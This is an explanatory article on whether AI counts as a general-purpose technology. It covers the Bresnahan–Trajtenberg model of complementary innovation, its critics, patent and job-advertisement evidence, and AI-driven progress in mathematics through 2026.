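# AI as a general-purpose technology, and why its pace of development is hard to predict

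## What is a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across many sectors of the economy, that keeps improving for decades, and that makes further invention more productive in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips. Economists developed the idea to explain why long periods of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. Many of them now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that perform tasks such as translating text, recognising faces or writing software. Some writers use the looser term "meta-technology".

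Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), they complained that economic models gave no way to distinguish the arrival of the microprocessor from that of one more electronic gadget. Economic historians had long written about steam and electricity as forces that reshaped whole economies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to connect the two literatures by asking which features of a steam engine or a silicon chip could give it such a role. Citations to the version published in 1995 levelled off between 2010 and 2016 and then climbed again. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that many of the newer citing papers discuss AI.

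### The three marks

A general-purpose technology is used across many sectors, continues to improve, and leads to complementary innovations. Reference works repeat this definition almost unchanged. In a dictionary of economics, for instance, Rousseau (2018) describes advances that pervade many sectors, improve rapidly, and lead to further innovations.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute the wide use of general-purpose technologies to a generic function, a simple operation that many products and processes turn out to need. Steam engines, and later electric motors, supplied continuous rotary motion. Workers sewed, polished and cut by hand, so few people would have predicted that a rotating shaft could do these jobs. Semiconductors supply binary logic. Engineers can break down what a watch or a washing machine does into steps that turn an input into an output, and a circuit can imitate most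 of those steps. Manufacturers first put transistors in hearing aids, then in radios, and then in televisions and computers. Eventually chips controlled the mixing of fuel and air in car engines, a task people had not thought of as computing.

A general-purpose technology has to keep improving long after its invention. Nuvolari (2019), in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, follows steam power from Newcomen's engine through Watt's separate condenser to the high-pressure engines of the nineteenth century. In the United States, the price of electric power fell steadily over the first three decades of the twentieth century while electric motors became more efficient, and their share of the horsepower installed in manufacturing rose from under 5% to over 80%. Chips improved even faster. An integrated circuit held a handful of components in the early 1960s and about a million in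 the early 1990s, and the price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent. As its price falls, a technology also becomes worth buying in more sectors.

The most distinctive feature of a general-purpose technology is complementary innovation, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "innovational complementarities" and other economists call co-invention. Users have to invent things themselves before the technology pays off fully, and each advance in the technology makes those inventions more worthwhile. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from belts and overhead shafts, so managers had to place machines according to how much power they drew. Electric motors on individual machines removed that constraint. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how American manufacturers then built lighter,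 single-storey plants, arranged machines so that materials flowed through quickly, and could alter one department without stopping the whole works. Much of the gain came from this redesign rather than from cheaper energy, which is one reason it took decades to arrive. Steam and computing also required reorganisation. The IMF (2025) points to the move of workers into factories for steam and the reshaping of firms' administration for computing.

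In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) observe that the light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but that the effect faded once the market was full. Output per hour stayed permanently higher but no longer grew faster. By contrast, a general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because its users keep inventing.

### How the loop works

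Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turned this into a small formal model. Picture a chipmaker and a number of sectors that buy its chips. Write z for the quality of the chip and w for its price. Each buying sector, a, chooses its own level of technology, Tₐ, by doing research that costs Cₐ(Tₐ). Its payoff before that cost is πₐ(w, z, Tₐ), so it picks Tₐ to make

πₐ(w, z, Tₐ) − Cₐ(Tₐ)

as large as possible. The assumption that drives everything else is that ∂²πₐ/∂z∂Tₐ is positive. In words, an extra unit of the sector's own technology is worth more when the chip is better. A car company gains more from clever engine-control software if the processor under the bonnet is fast enough to run it.

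From there the steps follow one another:

1. The chipmaker improves the chip, so z rises.
2. Research in the buying sectors now pays better, so firms there do more of it and each Tₐ rises.
3. More advanced users have more use for a good chip, so the chipmaker's return on raising quality goes up.
4. The chipmaker invests again, z rises further, and sectors that previously had no use for chips start buying them.

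Each round of improvement in this loop costs more than the last, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect every such technology to hit steep diminishing returns and give way to a successor. They assume the complementarity rather than derive it, so their model shows what follows if a technology has the third mark. Evidence is needed to tell whether a particular technology has it.

### Why both sides invest too little

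A loop of this kind can fail to start. Suppose that the chipmaker and the users must each decide whether to invest 10. If both invest, each gains 15. If only one invests, it gains nothing, because a fast chip without software is useless, and so is software that no chip can run. The net results are these:

| | Users invest | Users hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker invests** | 5 each | chipmaker −10, users 0 |
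| **Chipmaker holds back** | chipmaker 0, users −10 | 0 each |

The best outcome is for both sides to invest, and neither then has a reason to stop. But both holding back is also stable, because a side that invests alone loses 10. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, investing is worthwhile only if a firm thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to invest, because 15 times that probability must exceed the 10 the firm pays.

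Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own result is stronger, because they find too little innovation even when everybody expects the good outcome. In the example, if a further upgrade costs the chipmaker 4 and brings 3 to the chipmaker and 3 to its customers, the chipmaker will not make it, even though the total benefit is 6. No single price solves this. If the chipmaker sells at cost, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the chipmaker earns nothing from its research. If it charges enough to capture the whole benefit, users have no reason to do their own research. They conclude that under ordinary buying and selling, both sides innovate "too little, too late". Their proof assumes that the chipmaker's share of the surplus does not grow as chips get better, which they defend as plausible.

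Having many users also makes improvements harder to fund. A better chip benefits every sector that buys chips, so each sector would like the others to supply the demand that pays for it. Sometimes one large customer supplies enough demand to solve this problem. In the nineteenth century, railways and steamships needed stronger materials and would pay for them, and other industries then used the improved materials too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg see the Pentagon, IBM and the Bell telephone system as having played a similar role in early microelectronics, since all three wanted components well beyond what anyone could yet make. Long-term contracts between a chipmaker and its customers also help, but they are hard to enforce when neither side knows what the technology will look like in five years.

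Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model that last difficulty as a process in which the chipmaker and the users take turns, each releasing a new generation in response to the other's latest. How far ahead each side looks depends on a discount factor, δ, which they interpret as a measure of how well it can foresee the other's progress. When δ is zero, each side invests as though the other will never improve again. As δ rises, each step gets larger and the process settles at a higher level. Their example is Intel's 586 processor. Computer makers knew that it was due in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of its predecessor, so they could begin part of their design work early. Intel made circuit boards for personal computers at no profit, partly to learn what its customers would need next.

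In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a technology develops more slowly when its progress is hard to forecast. When users cannot tell what the core technology will be able to do in two years, they put off the investments that depend on it, so their demand grows more slowly and the core improves more slowly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call their treatment a shortcut, because a full one would model the uncertainty directly, and they do not estimate the size of the effect. They also wrote down a regression that could test the wider theory, in which a dollar of research on the core should raise productivity more than a dollar spent in any one user sector, but they left the estimation to later work.

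### Is it a real category?

Economic historians have been the hardest to persuade that the concept is useful. One objection is that the list of general-purpose technologies is too long. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), an official American summary, lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam engines and the internet. David and Wright were already worried in 1999 that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations* by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, wondered why the book included ships but not the screw, which is used in almost any machine. He added that some people will think the term is just a new name for things they have always known about.

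Nuvolari objects that even steam power fits the concept badly. Low-pressure and high-pressure engines looked alike but rested on different bodies of engineering knowledge, and engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping developed the high-pressure kind along largely separate lines. If each version counts as a new general-purpose technology, someone has to decide which improvements are big enough to qualify. If they are all one technology, its life spans more than a hundred years, and so many other inventions affected growth over that time that steam's contribution is very hard to isolate.

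The economic historian Alexander Field went further in 2011, doubting that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form one category. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2018) quotes two of his examples. The cotton gin had one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly any effect. Field also complained that theorists had the history of electricity wrong. They often cited the dynamo, but he argued that the critical invention for commercial power was the steam turbine.

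Bekar and colleagues respond with a longer definition. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many later inventions possible, and changes economic and often social and political life through some of them. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify because other pens can replace it. The importance of the cotton gin does not undermine the concept, since nobody claimed that only general-purpose technologies matter. They accept the criticism about the dynamo and say that the technology is the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing electric power, not a single device. Their definition does not include productivity. Lasers, which are used everywhere from hospitals to shop tills, meet all six conditions but caused no great upheaval because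 they fitted into the existing economy.

Bekar and colleagues concede that technologies lie along a continuum and that some will always fall near the line. Economists have the same problem when they sort industries into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive markets, so this seems a fair reply to the charge of vagueness. Their treatment of evidence is less convincing. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that electrical patents scored lower for generality than the theory would suggest. Bekar and colleagues reasonably point out that inventors of radios and household machines did not usually cite electricity in their patents. But they also argue that, outside simple cases such as the pen, failing to find the six characteristics never proves that a technology lacks them. The category is then not much use for settling disputes, because evidence can hardly ever show that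 a technology doesn't belong in it.

The criticism that economists apply the label after the fact also still holds. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990, and that the date of the change is debatable. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential to become one, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide use. Calling a technology as young as modern AI general-purpose is therefore partly a forecast.

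### Some basic terms of AI

In AI, the core technology is the model, the counterpart of the chip in the story above. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Software, rather than a person, sets these numbers during training by repeatedly adjusting them, using large amounts of text, images or other data, to improve the model's outputs. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that produce a score.

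An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to work through a task in many steps with little human help. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access. The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a kind of model, not the economists' term "general-purpose technology".

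## Does AI meet the definition?

AI probably meets the definition, although the evidence is stronger for some of the three marks than for others. It is clearly still improving, and people have found uses for it in most sectors. It is harder to show that those sectors are inventing new products and ways of working that build on it, which is the mark that matters most in the theory. Economists usually see the full effect of a general-purpose technology only decades later, so for AI they have had to rely on indirect evidence such as job advertisements and patents.

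Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) made an early attempt to answer this question, before ChatGPT existed, in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* They took 21 technologies from the consultancy Gartner's lists of much-hyped inventions, including blockchain, 3D printing, quantum computing and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Their data were advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards between 2010 and 2019, since a firm usually has to hire people with the right skills before it can do much with a technology. They measured wide use by how evenly the advertisements mentioning a technology were spread across industries, improvement by the share of those advertisements that were for research jobs, and complementary innovation by how evenly those research jobs were spread across industries.

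Machine learning and a group of related skills, such as data mining and natural language processing (software that handles human language), consistently ranked at or near the top. In 2019 they also looked more general-purpose than telecommunications, which other economists already classed as general-purpose, though it was an older technology by then. The job measures predicted later movements in patent-based measures, so job advertisements may give an earlier signal. But the ranking would have put something at the top even if none of the 21 technologies were general-purpose, and Goldfarb and colleagues accept that nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against.

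### Wide use

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has prompted newer tests. In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* by Calvino, Haerle and Liu. They reviewed the theory, assessed generative AI against each criterion using patents, benchmark results and surveys, and concluded that it has "considerable potential to qualify".

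Inventors sought patents on generative AI in more than twenty-one areas between 2000 and 2023, according to a study that used this count to measure wide use. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a marketing trade press account of the study, gives 32,780 applications in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions and 1,420 in banking and finance. People have clearly thought of uses in many fields, even if software has more than five times as many applications as medicine. The counts don't show how many hospitals or banks use these inventions, because a firm can patent something and never sell it.

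Job advertisements are a closer measure of actual use. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, spring 2026) reports that 31% of advertisements in the information sector, which includes software, mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. The average across all sectors was only 7%. The paper also uses a 2025 study in which the AI company Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to about 3,500 work tasks. Programmers and scientists used Claude far more than their share of jobs would predict. Occupations covering 87.6% of employment accounted for a share of the conversations roughly equal to their share of jobs, or lower.

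Many sectors use AI, but few use it heavily. Electric motors also supplied a very small share of the power in American factories at first, so limited early use does not rule out a technology as general-purpose.

### Continuing improvement

AI models score better on benchmarks every year, but the economic question is whether they get better for the same money. Calvino and colleagues point to training compute, which grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to PPC Land. That measures what developers put in. Watt's steam engine improved on Newcomen's by doing the same work with far less coal. A model that is twice as good because it cost ten times as much has not improved in that way.

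Baily and colleagues set a stricter test and look for gains that do not raise costs. They report that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. Graphics processors, which do most of the calculation, also improved. A $349 processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a unit of computing fell by about 98% in 17 years. Each extra page of training text, however, adds less as developers move from rich sources such as Wikipedia and scientific articles to noisier ones such as social media posts. Even so, AI passes this test more clearly than the other two, since the gains in chips and algorithms do not depend on guesses about future use.

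### Complementary innovation

Complementary innovations have to come from a technology's users, and many of the usual examples for AI do not. Baily and colleagues list ChatGPT, whose conversational interface replaced clumsier ways of using the same models, along with tools that let programmers hand over a whole debugging job and software that helps robots map their surroundings. These came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, which all supply AI. Agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims fit the theory better.

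Patents from outside the AI industry are better evidence. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, counts patent families, each covering one invention however many countries it is patented in. Inventors published about 14,000 new families on generative AI in 2023 and 37,808 in 2025. By 2025, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, held 1,144, most of them from the last two years. WIPO links them to running the grid and predicting when equipment will fail. The German industrial firm Bosch held 368.

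The totals are hard to interpret, though. Only about 9% of the 2025 families covered more than one country. Many are too new for their owners to have filed abroad, but some owners may not have thought it worth the cost. SoftBank, a Japanese company, accounted for almost 3,000 families, nearly all filed in 2023. OpenAI had just 35 patent filings in late 2025, so patent counts are a poor guide to a company's importance in AI.

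Citations show whether later inventors build on a patent. Calvino and colleagues found that more than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and that the citing patents covered more technical fields than the originals. Patents published in 2018 drew citations from 34 fields, including medical technology and transport. Some generative AI patents also cited inventions outside the field that had built on earlier generative AI. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop between makers and users would produce this pattern in patent records. Goldfarb and colleagues caution that citation data become meaningful only after about a decade, so these results are preliminary.

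In *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026) sorted patent families into 257,680 on core AI, 50,733 on traditional robots that follow fixed rules, and 7,626 on robots with AI built in. They then looked for years when the patenting trend in each group changed abruptly. In most technical fields, the trends for core AI and AI-enhanced robots both changed around 2010 and 2011. The trend for traditional robots changed much earlier in several fields, such as mechanical engineering, where it changed in 1991. AI-enhanced robots thus seem to follow the history of AI more than the history of automation.

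They also tested whether pairs of series share a long-run trend, meaning that they may drift apart for a while but come back together. In China, core AI and AI-enhanced robots shared a trend. In Japan they did too, but only in patents filed there, not in patents by Japanese applicants. In Europe, core AI shared a trend with traditional robots instead, again only in patents filed there. South Korea had the same pairing as Europe, but only in patents by its own applicants. Patents by American applicants showed no shared trend between any of the three groups.

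Guidetti and colleagues link the Chinese result to a state that pushes technology giants, universities and older firms into partnerships, and the American result to a market in which newcomers drive out incumbents. These explanations are plausible, but the tests do not identify causes. Each series has only 39 yearly values and ends in 2018, before generative AI took off. The researchers ran 30 tests, covering three pairs, five regions and two ways of assigning patents to countries, and one or two would probably come out positive by chance at the loosest threshold they used.

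All of this work depends on deciding which patents count as AI. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four existing methods to the American patents granted between 1990 and 2019:

| Method | What counts as an AI patent | Number found | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | the text mentions terms from neural networks, robotics or language processing | 54,000 | accelerating |
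| Science | the patent cites AI research | 178,000 | slowing |
| WIPO | keywords combined with patent-office codes for computing | 159,000 | accelerating |
| US patent office | a trained program picks it out from its text and citations | 595,000 | slowing |

The four methods of identifying AI patents agreed on only about 10,000 out of 732,000, or 1.37%. Depending on the method, AI made up 3% to 17% of American patents in 2019. Yet Hötte and colleagues found that AI looked general-purpose under all four methods, based on how fast it grew, how many fields cited it and how many fields its patents belonged to. Agreement among such different samples makes the result harder to dismiss, but it may also mean that any large, fast-growing branch of computing would pass the same tests.

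### A method of invention

Economists call a technology that makes research itself more productive, such as the microscope, an "invention of a method of invention". Such a technology need not be general-purpose. Some industries, such as banking, have little use for a microscope. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both general-purpose and an invention of a method of invention. A model can repair the flawed parts of a telescope image by using patterns in other images, whereas older methods smoothed over the gap. It can also pick out attitudes in huge collections of text, which lets social scientists study questions they previously could not. Researchers are also building "digital twins", simulated copies of patients or materials, which may let them do some drug or materials research with fewer institutions involved.

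The evidence that AI has already made research more productive is thinner. Baily and colleagues' index of AI-related American patents began to climb in 2018, was 50% higher by 2019 and has stayed there since. That timing fits the publication in 2017 of the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, better than the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The patents also cover research on AI rather than research done with it. From 2023 about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in conference calls, but this could partly be fashion. Scientists' heavy use of Claude is more direct evidence, though Baily and colleagues leave open whether AI saves researchers time on writing once they have checked and edited its drafts.

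### The case against the label

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, called the label "general-purpose technology" premature for AI and likely to prove wrong. They objected mainly that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In 2017 fewer than 3% of American firms were using or even testing machine learning, and the other kinds of AI in the survey were no more common. In 2019 AI jobs made up 2.4% of job advertisements in the information sector and 0.1% in construction. Firms that did adopt AI mostly used it to replace older software in activities that already ran on software, such as online retail and advertising.

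They also objected that it was misleading to speak of one technology improving, because AI gets better when chips, data and algorithms advance together, often in bursts. They added that AI has substitutes, since a firm could go back to its old way of handling personnel decisions. They thought firms were slow to take up AI because suppliers had to gather data and train a model before they had anything to sell, whereas electrification was slow because buyers had to reorganise.

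Vannuccini and Prytkova proposed calling AI a large technical system instead. Historians and sociologists of technology use this term for railways, telephone networks and electricity supply, which combine equipment with firms, rules and people. Such a system has builders who hold its parts together, and in AI these are chiefly the big technology companies. It also has "reverse salients", parts that lag and hold back the rest. In health care, for example, privacy rules limit the medical data available for training. As the system grows, it gathers momentum and becomes harder to redirect, so they wanted governments to pay attention early to who controls it.

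Much of Vannuccini and Prytkova's factual case no longer holds. The Census Bureau found about 17% of American firms using AI in March 2026, although that figure covers all kinds of AI together and the 2017 survey asked about each separately. They also assumed that an AI system does one job, such as recognising images, but a single generative model now writes, translates and programs. It also comes already trained, so many buyers no longer have to wait for a supplier to build one. The industry studies that Baily and colleagues summarise attribute the remaining delays largely to regulation, skill shortages and the cost of adoption, which are mostly problems on the buyer's side. By Vannuccini and Prytkova's criterion, this makes AI look more like electricity than it did in 2021.

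The objection about substitutes was always weak, since a factory owner in 1900 could also have gone back from electric motors to steam. Their point about shallow use still holds in many occupations. They were also right that AI is a system of interdependent parts, but such a system can still be a general-purpose technology. Electricity supply is one of their own examples of a large technical system, and electricity is on every list of general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues already expect a general-purpose technology to develop with a cluster of supporting ones. The definition of a large technical system is also easy to meet, because a technology can count as "large" if one sector uses it heavily or if many use it a little.

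The concept of a general-purpose technology is useful for thinking about who controls AI. Hötte and colleagues found by all four of their methods that a few firms account for much of the invention in AI. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's result that markets invest too little in general-purpose technologies is a standard argument for public support, but Hötte and colleagues warn that such support could entrench the leading firms unless governments also act on competition.

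### Is AI different in kind from electricity?

Vannuccini and Prytkova argued in 2021 that AI is closer to an invention of a method of invention than to a general-purpose technology, because it can search through possible drugs or product designs itself. Electricity made it worthwhile for manufacturers to redesign their factories, but people still had to do the designing. The argument has become stronger since. A bolder version is that AI differs in kind from electricity because it can do the cognitive work that earlier technologies left to people.

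In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better core technology, with quality z, raises the payoff from a user's own inventions but doesn't change their cost, Cₐ(Tₐ). If AI does part of the inventing, the cost also depends on z and becomes Cₐ(Tₐ, z), and each further step in the user's technology gets cheaper as AI improves. In the earlier example, a user who spent 10 to gain 15 had to be more than two-thirds sure that its supplier would invest too. If AI cuts the cost to 6, the user only has to be more than 40% sure. More users would then invest early, and the long wait for complementary innovation would shorten.

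How much AI changes work depends on how much of a job it can do without a person. In the Claude data that Baily and colleagues use, programmers asked the model to automate a task, rather than work through it with them, in more than half of their requests. Economists did so in about 23%. The data date from around the start of 2025, and agents have become more capable since, so the shares may well be higher now. But if a person still has to check the result or persuade colleagues to change how they work, that step limits the overall pace, however fast the rest becomes. Earlier machines also took over some mental work, such as arithmetic, so AI differs from them partly in degree.

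The claim is therefore conditional. An AI system that did all of the inventing would still have the three marks of a general-purpose technology, but the decades that factories took to adapt to electricity would be a bad guide to how long its effects would take.

### What the label predicts about growth

Economists can agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still disagree about how much it will add to growth. *From AI investment to GDP growth* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) contrasts two models. Daron Acemoglu (2025) stresses automation and expects modest productivity gains and possibly lower demand for workers. Davidson and colleagues (2026) allow AI to add to the effective supply of labour and speed up the creation of knowledge, in which case it can raise long-run growth. The two models differ mainly in how much cognitive work they assume AI will take over and how that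 affects research.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology suggests that its gains will last longer than those from an ordinary invention and will depend on what users do with it, but doesn't indicate how large the gains will be or when they will come. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later. Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy" rise in labour productivity from generative AI, but think its size and timing could plausibly vary widely. Meanwhile, companies are spending money they cannot easily recover on data centres and power plants, and past investment booms of this kind did substantial damage when the forecasts behind them proved wrong.

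It is also unclear what baseline to compare generative AI's effect with. Machine learning and older digital technologies already contribute to productivity growth, and Baily and colleagues suspect that their effect is fading. Suppose that productivity grows by 1.5% a year and that these technologies supply half a percentage point of it. If their contribution disappears, generative AI has to add half a point just to keep growth at 1.5%. It could then succeed without visibly changing the national figures.

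## Does AI speed up research in other fields?

AI has clearly sped up research in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within hours. It has probably done much less so far in sciences where researchers have to wait for experiments. This matters for economic growth because a technology that makes research more productive can affect growth for longer than one that only makes production cheaper.

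### From hybrid corn to deep learning

Hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in 1957, is the classic example of an invention that is itself a method of inventing. Breeders cross inbred lines of corn to get seed that yields more than either parent. But a hybrid that thrives in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region, and Griliches treated hybrid corn as a way of inventing new varieties rather than as one invention. The need to breed for each region helps explain why farmers in Alabama got good hybrids about a decade after farmers in Iowa. Seed companies went first to the regions where they expected the most profit.

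Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied the idea to deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. They distinguished it from robots and other AI that mainly automates existing work. They suggested that deep learning might be a general-purpose method of invention, and that this could matter more than its direct effect on production. Griliches's breeders had a method for a few crops, whereas deep learning can search for patterns in protein structures, galaxies or court records. Cockburn and colleagues also found that research on learning systems had shifted strongly towards applications since 2009. This is evidence that researchers were using the method, but it doesn't show whether they were discovering more with it.

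An example shows why faster research matters for growth. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year because researchers keep finding new ideas. An ordinary invention that makes every firm 10% more productive raises output by 10% once, and growth then returns to 2%. A tool that makes researchers 10% more productive adds almost nothing in the first year but raises growth to 2.2%. Output with the research tool would overtake output with the ordinary invention after about 49 years, and the gap would then keep growing. If the tool doubled researchers' productivity, growth would rise to 4% and output would overtake after about five years.

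The example assumes that ideas never get harder to find. If they do, a single improvement in research tools raises growth only for a while, and the economy then returns to its old growth rate at a higher level of output. Growth stays higher only if the tools keep improving. The example also assumes that firms can use what researchers discover, which is a large assumption in pure mathematics.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

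Mathematics is a good place to look for a speed-up because mathematicians had listed many open problems before AI could solve any of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so the recent annual pace was sixteen times the previous record. During those six months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems.

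Ranking problems by mentions prevents AI companies from choosing which ones count. But a paper may mention a famous problem only in passing, or because its own theorem assumes the answer, so the ranking measures attention rather than difficulty or usefulness. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having AI models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of AI-written proofs on 6 October included apparent solutions to 90 of these 500. The two rankings have different flaws, and AI has made substantial progress on the problems in both.

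Counterexamples appear to be a minority of AI's mathematical results, even though a computer can search through many cases and a single one can disprove a conjecture. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, or 21%.

The success rate in that release also depends on which problems are counted. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it posed, and it had solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. It withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model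 failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of mathematics are hard for it.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total per result would be about eleven times higher, which is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the years such problems usually take. Some results cost much more. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, Port reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Port puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more.

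METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks that mathematical discovery has probably accelerated but finds it hard to say by how much. Submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas within a year, but nobody has a good measure of what the extra papers are worth. On the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), but some of them had been solved years earlier and someone had only just noticed.

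### How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

The most famous result of 2026 concerns prime numbers, which only 1 and the number itself divide evenly. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

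in which s can be a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to values of s for which this sum has no finite total. The function equals zero at certain points, and apart from one well-understood family, all these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann guessed that the real part is always exactly ½.

The positions of the Riemann zeta function's zeros limit the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x. On 6 October OpenAI published a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits this error to roughly x to the power 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and OpenAI's theorem allows an error of around 10²¹ in the estimate, ignoring smaller factors. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is only around 10¹².

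Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to Port, Alpöge proposed the initial strategy, and Claude later found several surprising steps that were critical to the proof. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reproduces a news report, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Most public information about who did what comes from Alpöge, so it is hard to divide the credit more exactly.

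Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A Lean proof consists of a statement of the theorem and the steps that lead to it. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems that it has already checked, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mathematicians could therefore check the proof without following Alpöge's argument, by running the code, which took hours, and making sure that the theorem stated in it was really the Riemann hypothesis.

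A theorem is usually quicker to read than its proof. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of OpenAI's 7/8 theorem is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of Riemann's function, whereas the written proof runs to 199 pages. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) reports that, the day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib said they had "full confidence" in the proof. It also follows a physics graduate student who claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and says that experts remain satisfied with the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

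AI saved less time than the wait since 1859 suggests. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a different route. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and saw no major gaps. If Masullo can finish it, AI brought the answer forward by perhaps a few years.

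Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was stated correctly. The website Left to Solve, which lets volunteers point their AI agents at open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says that some were valid proofs of problems that had been mistranslated into Lean, and that many others came from an encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from lists of important problems.

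### Proofs that nobody understands yet

A method of invention is most valuable when other people can build on its results. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, mathematicians adapted its main technique and disproved another major conjecture a week later.

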